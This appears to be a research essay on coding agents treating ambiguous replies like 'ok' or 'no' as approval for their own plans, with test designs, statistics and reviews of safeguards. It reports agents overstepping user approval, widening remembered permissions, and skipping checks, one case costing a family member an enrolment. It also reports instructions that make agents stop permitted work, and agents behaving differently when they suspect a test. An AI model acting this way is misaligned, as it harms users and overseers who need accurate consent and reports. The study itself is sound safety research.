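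The test also needs some versions in which the agent can undo the change and some in which it can't. Under the earlier calculation, an agent may act on weaker approval when a mistake is easy to undo, so readers should judge these versions separately. Changing something is usually riskier than leaving it alone, but the deer dilemma suggests a way to reverse this. If a scheduled clean-up will delete the old tests tonight, the agent can propose either stopping it or letting it run, and doing nothing would be the destructive choice.

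For replies in other languages, native speakers should provide the baseline, and the agent should phrase its question without "not", since languages differ in how they answer negative questions. Some runs should include a message that the harness has switched from planning to building. If that message makes the agent change the setting more often after both proposals, it adds general eagerness. If it makes the agent carry out whatever it proposed, it adds plan-directed bias. Running this version with "no" as the reply would test one explanation of the "No" incident.

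Researchers could also include a neutral version in which the agent lists both options and recommends neither. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison by asking each question as a neutral choice between two options and in several yes-no forms. The neutral version could show whether proposing a change influences the agent as much as proposing no change.

The whole test should be run both with the model's reasoning on and with it off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about unrelated matters, such as whether it would take more resources than it needed. With reasoning on, its answers were about as good as those of a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it gave acceptable answers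 30 percentage points less often than that copy. An agent might likewise pass a test of short replies with reasoning on, then fail when a developer turns its reasoning down to save money.

Testing every combination of five controls with two settings each (author, firmness, reversibility, language and mode message) would take 25,600 agent runs for each reply, at 400 runs per combination of settings and proposal. Changing one control at a time would take 4,800 runs, but would miss combined effects, such as a mode message that matters only when the agent is already firmly committed.

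### How many runs and judgments

The excess gap depends on four percentages, two from the agent and two from the readers. If each comes from n independent runs or judgments, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(sum of p × (1 − p) / n over the four percentages)

where p is each percentage written as a fraction. With n at 400, the margin for the "fine" example is 9.5 points, so the excess of 15 could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 25. For "no", the margin is 7 points. The margin on general eagerness after "fine" is about 5 points, so the 2.5-point difference could easily be chance.

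Kaplan puts the smallest effect a study would detect 80% of the time at 2.8 standard errors. Here that is about 14 points, so 400 runs or judgments per percentage are barely enough to detect an excess of 15 points. Detecting an excess half that size would take four times as many.

These margins assume that every run is independent, but ten runs of the same conversation tend to resemble one another. If ten such runs carry only as much information as four runs of different conversations, 400 runs count as 160. If the same is true of the readers' judgments, the margin grows from 9.5 to 15 points and the excess after "fine" is no longer clearly different from zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but calculated the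 uncertainty from at most 18 dilemmas.

Adding new conversations therefore helps more than rerunning the same few. In Miller's worked example, answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it four times reduces the variance by half, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds.

Researchers should recover some precision by using the same conversations for both proposals, and for both the agent and the readers. They can calculate the excess gap for each conversation, which cancels out anything that affects all four percentages equally, and then average the gaps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments analysed in pairs can detect differences several times smaller.

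### Readers who disagree

*From Inertia to Objectivity* kept only cases on which its annotators agreed, but this test needs conversations on which readers disagree. A few readers aren't enough to identify them. If 70% of people would read a reply as approval, five readers would still all agree 17% of the time, while twenty almost never would.

The same person's judgments are also related, because someone who takes "fine" as a yes will do so throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between models in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using 350 conversations that the same 123 people had each rated for safety. In one comparison, the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a difference, was 0.019 when they ignored that the same people had rated every conversation and 0.045 when they allowed for it.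 They recommend considering more raters per item than the usual three to five.

Each reader should see only one version of a conversation, because someone who saw both might adjust one answer to match the other. The readers should resemble the agent's users. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans, which suits questions about morality. For a coding agent, people who use coding agents would be a better sample.

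Readers may also lean toward a proposal just because someone has made it. If they do, subtracting their gap from the agent's hides that tendency in the agent.

### Asking the user

Only the user can say what they meant, and outsiders can be poor at guessing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people which emotions they had expressed in 729 of their own social media posts, then asked other people to judge the same posts. Agreement between the two ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers of short replies would probably do better, because deciding whether someone has approved a change is much easier than choosing among 28 emotion labels. *Online vs Offline* (2024) cites a study of dialogue in which participants and outside annotators perceived the same conversations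 differently.

A harness could pause a small random share of sessions right after an unclear reply and ask the user whether they had approved the proposal, rejected it or only read it. The question has to come before the agent acts, because users who have seen a good result may say they wanted it all along. The pauses should be rare, or people will write their replies with the follow-up question in mind. The options should include "I hadn't decided", since someone who typed "ok" without reading the proposal had no opinion about it.

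The two baselines are how other readers interpret the reply and what the user meant by it. An agent can read a reply as any sensible person would and still be wrong about what the user wanted. That would be a misunderstanding rather than bias, and clearer questions might prevent it. The case for bias is much stronger if the agent's readings differ from both baselines, always in favour of its plan.

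### Keeping the test realistic

An agent that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than usual, and an ambiguous "fine" just before a deletion might well look like a trap. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures this suspicion by counting how often models mention a test without prompting and by checking whether they can distinguish tests from real sessions when asked. Neither measure would detect every unspoken suspicion.

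The mirrored design partly protects the measurement from the effects of suspicion. Suspicion that makes the agent equally cautious after both proposals doesn't change the gap, but the gap will be too small if a proposal to delete something raises more suspicion than a proposal to keep it.

Tests seem more realistic when they start from real sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a judge model compared transcripts with genuine coding sessions and chose the more realistic one. It chose the researchers' continuations of real sessions 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and entirely invented sessions 29%. In 5 of 900 continuations, the models voiced a suspicion that they were being tested, but never with certainty.

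For short replies, researchers could take SWE-chat sessions, stop each one where the agent made a proposal, write a mirrored version of that proposal and replace the user's answer with "fine", "ok" or "no". Baumann and colleagues link the sessions to saved versions of the code, so researchers could often restore the files and let the agent run real commands. They would need to limit the number of sessions from each project. The continuation study allowed at most four per project, because a random sample of 100 would have included about 31 from a single project.

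The mirrored proposal may not fit the history. If an agent has spent an hour replacing the old tests, a proposal to keep them will look strange, and both the agent and the readers may react to that strangeness. People should first check that both versions read naturally. *Useless but Safe?* did this for a sample of its simulated user messages, and a majority of annotators judged 82% of them natural.

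Selecting conversations for ambiguity also affects the result. Lee and colleagues kept dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers as a follower of different moral philosophies. On these, the eight models chose inaction in both versions 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas. An excess gap of 15 points on replies selected for ambiguity would therefore be weak evidence of how often agents misread replies in ordinary use.

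### Results that would show no bias

A result near zero means little unless the test can detect bias. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference had to be zero. On one set of questions, 2 of 40 such comparisons appeared to show a difference, as chance predicts. Kaplan also trained models to misbehave to known degrees and checked that the measurements detected this.

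Researchers could do something similar here by telling a copy of the agent to treat every unclear reply as agreement with its proposal. If that copy always complied and supplied a fifth of the runs, the measured gap after "fine" would rise from 30 to 44 points. A test that missed this rise would be too imprecise to rule out much.

The table shows how to interpret different results after "fine", if readers would make the change in 60% and 45% of cases.

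| Agent's rates of change | Excess gap | Average rate compared with readers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 0 | 0 | No bias |
| 80% and 65% | 0 | +20 | General eagerness |
| 40% and 25% | 0 | −20 | General reluctance |
| 55% and 50% | −10 | 0 | Yielding |
| 70% and 40% | +15 | +2.5 | Plan-directed bias, if other replies agree |

To conclude that there is no bias, researchers would need to find an excess gap close to zero after several different replies and state how much bias could remain undetected. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. With 400 independent runs or judgments per percentage, an excess gap of exactly zero after "fine" would rule out a bias of more than about 8 percentage points in either direction. Ruling out a bias of more than 5 points would take about 1,000 runs or judgments per percentage, and more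 if the measured gap weren't exactly zero.

The replies also have to be ambiguous enough for bias to affect how an agent reads them. If an agent turned the setting off in 99% of runs after each proposal, its gap would be zero whether or not it favoured its plan.

Researchers should also repeat the test with other ways of proposing the same step, such as "I'll turn it off next" and "I'd suggest turning it off", because a bias that doesn't appear with one pair of wordings may appear with another. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias in Huang's comparison of "approve" and "oppose" questions. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order, the model had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative answer, the largest of any model tested.

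## Rules for handling unclear replies, and what tests of them show

If an agent does favour its own plan, its developers could stop the model from deciding what a reply permits, instruct it to be more careful, have a second model read the reply, or restrict what the agent may do on weak evidence. Researchers have tested versions of these rules, but mostly on other kinds of ambiguity, such as which of two customers a request refers to, so the results apply to an ambiguous "ok" only by analogy.

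### Approval enforced by software

A harness can keep certain tools locked until the user approves through a menu or types a fixed word. If bretonium's session had used such a lock, the tools would have stayed locked after the "No", however the model interpreted it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Authorization Closure Graph*. It records what the user has permitted, the facts each permission depends on, and the consequences that follow. When the agent tries to change something, the system compares the action with this record. It allows the action, blocks it because a company rule forbids it, or asks for the missing fact or permission.

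Suppose a user approves flights for two passengers at up to $100 each, then changes the second passenger's date, and the new flight costs $120. The software discards only the permissions that depended on the old date. It leaves the first passenger's booking approved and asks whether to raise the limit for the second.

To approve an action, the user reads a description of it and replies with exactly "CONFIRM". Replies such as "ok", "fine" and "yes" don't count as approval. Each confirmation allows one action to be taken once, and lapses if the action changes. The user must also confirm any consequences not stated in the request. For example, a customer who pays a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate loses $152, so the customer must approve that loss as well as the booking.

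The researchers tested three models as customer service agents on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench, with another model playing the customers. The benchmark's written policies, like those of its predecessor tau-bench, require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. This rule is only an instruction, so the model itself decides whether the customer has said yes. The researchers counted a change as unsafe if it broke the company's policy or lacked adequate authorization. With the instructions alone, agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of 492 runs, compared with 8 when the software enforced approval.

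The agents completed as many tasks as before, or more, in five of the six combinations of model and task type, so the improvement didn't come from refusing to work. In the sixth, DeepSeek V4 Flash on retail tasks, completion fell from 87.7% to 85.1%.

The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the airline tasks.

| Version | Unsafe runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Written policy only | 49 |
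| Software checks each action separately | 19 |
| Full system, without separate approval of consequences | 18 |
| Full system | 6 |

Checking each action accounts for most of the improvement. But unsafe runs tripled when users approved an action without also approving its consequences. So if there is no backup, an agent that asks "Shall I delete the old tests?" should say so. The researchers ran each task only once per model, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

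The fixed word probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler system that required confirmation of the exact action, and it still had 41 unsafe runs out of 492. Some failures had nothing to do with how the customer replied. In one, an agent misread the refund policy, and the customer approved a cancellation believing it came with a full refund.

Reusing old approvals is also risky. In 936 constructed cases, researchers changed permissions or facts after an approval, then tested whether the action was still allowed. Software that reused the old approval acted wrongly in 702 of them. The researchers designed most of the cases so that the approval no longer held, so this figure doesn't show how often approvals expire in practice. Software that asked for everything again was safe but slow. When the user could answer only four questions, this software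 reached the right outcome in 25% of cases, compared with 92% for the full system.

The main drawback is that developers must describe in advance what each tool does and what it depends on. This is feasible for cancelling an order, but much harder for a coding agent whose commands can do almost anything. The simulated customers also never lost patience, but a person who types "yes, go on" and gets the same request back might. The two models that judged safety weren't told which system produced each conversation, but "CONFIRM" is easy to recognise and may have made them more likely to rate the actions as authorized.

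Enforced approval also doesn't make an agent better at reading replies. If a harness locked the setting in the earlier mirrored test, the setting would stay unchanged after a reply of "fine", whether the agent had proposed changing it or leaving it alone. The lock would replace any bias toward the plan with a general bias against acting, which is often preferable for permanent changes.

### What aviation did about "OK"

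Aviation has an example of an ambiguous "OK". On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM plane had begun his take-off without clearance. His co-pilot, who was reading the route instructions back to the tower, added that they were now "at take-off". The controller seems to have understood that the plane was in position and waiting. He answered "OK", then told it to stand by for take-off. Interference from a simultaneous transmission by the other plane's crew obscured most of the controller's message after "OK".

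The plane was already moving when the "OK" came, so the "OK" didn't start the take-off. But it sounded like agreement to a crew carrying out its plan, and the words that would have corrected them didn't get through.

Aviation authorities afterwards tightened the standard phrases. Controllers and pilots now say "take-off" only when a controller gives or cancels permission to take off, and say "departure" at other times. Crews must also read back the important parts of a clearance instead of just acknowledging it. A reserved word is useful because nobody says it for any other reason, and "CONFIRM" has the same advantage over "ok". But pilots train for years to use these phrases, and most people who use an agent have had no training.

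### Instructions to the model

Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions takes almost no effort. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested an addition of this kind in its experiment with matching reservations. It began, "You act on the user's behalf and only within what their words authorize." If a description fitted several records or none, or if a record contradicted the user, the agent was to report the problem and ask.

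When the search showed one record but reported two matches, the instruction cut the share of runs in which the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. But many agents also stopped acting when only one record matched and there was nothing to ask about. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, went from acting in 95% of these clear cases to 5%. The researchers classed the instruction as a blanket brake for 16 of the 36 agents and as a selective check for only seven. One of the seven, gpt-oss-120b, acted every time one record matched and never when two did.

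Six of those seven agents usually opened the second record before deciding, so the instruction seems to have worked best when it led agents to check that record. When the search gave no sign of a second record, every agent acted about equally often whether or not one existed. An agent that is unsure what "ok" meant has no second record to open. It can reread the conversation, but if the meaning is still unclear, the instruction might just make it ask after every "ok". The newest Claude and GPT models may gain little from the instruction, because they already stopped without it when the search counted a second record.

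Other text in the prompt can also override a vaguer instruction. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) told agents to be careful with irreversible actions and to "check with the user when warranted". Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never acted without the required check when it had no memory of the user, but it usually did so when given a note from an earlier session saying that the user disliked being asked.

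### A second model that reads only the reply

If an agent's long record of its own work influences how it reads "ok", a model that hasn't seen that record might read the word more fairly. Nobody has tested this on replies, but *From Inertia to Objectivity* tested a similar idea on search results. Its filter gives a model the task, the search query and the results, but not the agent's history. The table compares how often models chose the wrong next step when they judged results as part of their own work and when they used the filter.

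| Model | Useless results: own history | Useless results: filter | Useful results: own history | Useful results: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 20% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 54% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 13% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 28% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-max | 74% | 49% | 2% | 0% |

The filter reduced errors by 9 to 68 percentage points when results were useless. It made little difference when they were useful, except with GPT-4o. This is a much better trade-off than the written instruction achieved with most agents, because the filter mainly changed the cases that needed changing.

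The effect on finished work was smaller. GPT-4o answered 61.8% of 165 research questions correctly with the full system and 59.4% without the filter, a difference of four questions. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the filter, which could not see the agent's history, reduced the average number of searches from 9.4 to 7.6. A filter that could see the history reduced it only from 9.6 to 8.9, which suggests that the filter works better without the history.

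Leaving out context also causes mistakes. The filter sometimes rejected a page because its short summary looked irrelevant, although the answer was further down the page. In one case it skipped a company's annual report because the summary gave only the title and date. A reader that saw only "Shall I delete the old tests?" and "ok" could make the same kind of mistake because it would miss the user's earlier remark that the tests were dead weight. The reader should therefore see everything the user has written and what the agent said just before the reply, but not the agent's reasoning or its record of work. It should also be able to answer "unclear".

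The harness would have to enforce the second reader's verdict. The same research system has another module that checks the final answer step by step and suggests changes, which the main agent may overrule. That is sensible for research questions, but for permission it would return the decision to the agent whose judgment was in doubt. The second reader could also favour the agent's proposal, since it still sees that proposal and may have had similar training.

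Developers could instead try to train the bias out, perhaps with a corrective loss like the one described earlier. The filter's creators trained an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for the right choice immediately after a search. The trained model showed almost no preference for its own searches, but it still made errors with about a third of useless results (33% when the search appeared to be its own and 31% when it didn't).

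### Restating the step and waiting

An agent can also say how it understood the reply and wait for an answer. It might write, "I take that as approval to delete the old tests folder, which has no backup. Shall I delete it?" Because the question is worded positively, "yes" and "no" have clear meanings.

An agent must wait for the user to respond after stating how it understood a reply. In the "continué" incident, the agent wrote that it would proceed with the user's approval and ran the installer in the same turn, so the user could see what the agent had understood but had no chance to correct it.

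Asking for confirmation works only if the answer can settle the question. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, two of the newest models served customers who shared a name and postcode with someone else. The models changed the wrong account 14 times after questioning which account was the right one. In ten of those cases, the model went ahead after the customer gave an answer that didn't distinguish the two accounts. The customer's answer didn't identify the right account in any of the 14. An agent might similarly ask what "ok" meant, get "fine" in return and treat the question as settled.

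Software can prevent agents from changing the wrong account by asking the customer for a detail instead of a yes. With the original customer lookup, 13 agents changed the wrong account in 26% of conversations when the other customer with the same name came first in the database. The same researchers changed the lookup so that it revealed no account until the customer supplied a matching street address. Agents then couldn't change the wrong account as long as the customer gave their true address. They completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when only one customer had that name.

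Before deleting a folder, an agent could likewise ask the user to type its name instead of accepting "ok". Someone who says "yes" to everything would then have to stop and look. But typing names is tedious, so it suits only rare and serious actions. The researchers didn't test the address check with customers who had forgotten their address or lied about it.

Asking too many questions is a problem, but an agent can avoid some of them by checking facts itself. Li and colleagues tested their method for choosing between asking the user, checking the records and acting. On tau-bench, it completed 28.2% of tasks, about 4.6 points more than the best earlier method, and needed about two fewer steps per task. The success rate was low partly because the agent used a small model.

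### Doing what can be undone, and saying so

If the agent can move the old tests to a recoverable folder, it could do that after a weak "ok" and tell the user at once, instead of asking a question first. This is often the better choice under the calculation for acting on unclear replies. The rule works only if the agent does tell the user.

As noted earlier, 11 of 12 agents mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs where they took a reversible action. Agents can also be much more likely to act when the action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested 13 agents on a set of tasks where the user gave one clear instruction followed by an ambiguous one. Reversibility raised the rate of acting by 21 to 44 percentage points for four of them, but these four did not reliably mention the other match.

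Telling the user about the other option after a permanent action doesn't help either. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs where it made a permanent cancellation, but only after cancelling.

A harness could write the notice itself and include a button to restore the files, so that disclosure didn't depend on the model. But a user who typed "ok" and went home might not see the notice until the next day, which would be too late if the system empties the recovery folder overnight.

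### Permission that spreads to other tasks

A user who is tired of questions may reply, "Just handle it, don't ask." This clearly applies to the step in question, but it is unclear whether it applies to anything else. Many agents keep notes on their users between sessions, and Liang and colleagues tested what happens when those notes include such a reply.

In one test, agents received 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received the note and a high-stakes task where it should have checked with the user first. The table shows how often agents in 100 coding scenarios acted without checking. The middle column shows the results when the agent received the full earlier conversation instead of its note.

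| Model | No memory | Earlier conversation | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The effect also appeared in everyday tasks. After one user said "Just handle it, don't ask" about a to-do file, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note saying that the user preferred "decisive action without confirmation prompts". Later, a user asked it to cancel a duplicate appointment. An optional check would have shown that the two appointments belonged to different people. Without the note, the agent ran the check and kept the appointment in all ten attempts. With the note, it cancelled the appointment in all ten, and a family member lost their last chance to enrol before a deadline.

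Agents' notes are part of the problem, since a model judge rated 93% of them as broader than what the user had said. But agents with narrower notes still acted without checking in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest notes, so reading the notes for overbroad wording wouldn't catch most of the danger. Every model was also less careful when it had the full conversation, even though that kept the original context.

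The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in real use. In every scenario, the user had just requested the action. The results therefore show that a remembered reply can make agents more eager to act in general, but not that it makes them favour their own plans.

Liang and colleagues suggest that agents store each permission with its scope, and ask the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They haven't tested either idea. It also seems useful to store what a user's words usually mean separately from what the user has permitted. If a user types "ok" to approve things, that is evidence about what a later "ok" means. But a note that the user doesn't want to be asked is a permission, and it should expire with the task that prompted it.

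### When people approve everything

Every rule that relies on asking becomes weaker as people get used to saying yes. Anthropic earlier reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a figure of 97%. Many prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is partly reasonable. Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with, but people also seem to read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

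Anthropic also had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate was lower later in a session, at 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Even so, the result is a serious concern for rules based on asking. About 86% of testers approved the dangerous command, whereas in the earlier example of the permanent deletion, asking became worse than waiting once about 16% of the users who hadn't approved the deletion said "yes" out of habit.

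Anthropic addresses this problem with auto mode, the reviewing model described earlier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Combining its decisions with the testers' would have raised that to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode allowed. These figures don't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which matters because a system that blocked everything would score 100%.

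Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so auto mode may not fully explain the difference. All this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product.

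Auto mode only partly solves the problem of unclear replies, because it checks for dangerous actions. If an agent misreads "ok" and makes a harmless but unwanted change, auto mode probably won't block it. Anthropic's launch warning about ambiguous intent also applies to unclear replies. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

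Removing some prompts could make the rest more effective, because people may read them if they see only two a day. Frequent prompts also lead people to turn protection off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

Anthropic's advice to users bases the need for human review mainly on how much damage an action could do. It still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The paragraph that Milco found in Claude Code's instructions follows the same principle. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't account for how clearly the user replied. An agent could follow it and still treat every "hm" as approval for a small change.

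### A proposed set of responses

The proposal in the table below combines these findings with the earlier ones on what short replies mean. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It applies when the agent has already checked everything it can on its own and nothing earlier in the conversation settles what the reply means.

The right-hand column applies to any outcome that is hard to reverse, even one that will happen if the agent does nothing, such as the scheduled clean-up in the earlier example. The agent should pause that clean-up while it waits, if it has permission. Where the table says "confirm", the agent states the step and its consequences and waits for a clear answer. The harness keeps the action locked until the agent gets one.

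| Reply | Easy to undo | Permanent or serious |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "go ahead" after one plain question | Do it | Do it if the question stated the consequences; otherwise confirm |
| "Ok" or "fine" after one plain question | Do it, and say how to undo it | Confirm |
| "Ok" after an announcement or a message with several points | Do it only if it is part of the task, and say so at once; otherwise ask | Confirm |
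| "Hm", "right" or "I see" | Carry on with work the user has already permitted, and leave this step | Leave this step, and ask if the work depends on it |
| "Yes" to a negative or either-or question | Ask again with a plain positive question | Ask again, then confirm |
| "No" to one plain, positive question | Don't do it; ask what the user wants instead if the work depends on it | Don't do it, and keep the action locked |
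| "Just handle it, don't ask" | Do this step, and stop asking about similar small steps in this task | Do this step if the question stated the consequences; ask again about any other |
| No reply | Carry on with work the user has already permitted | Wait |
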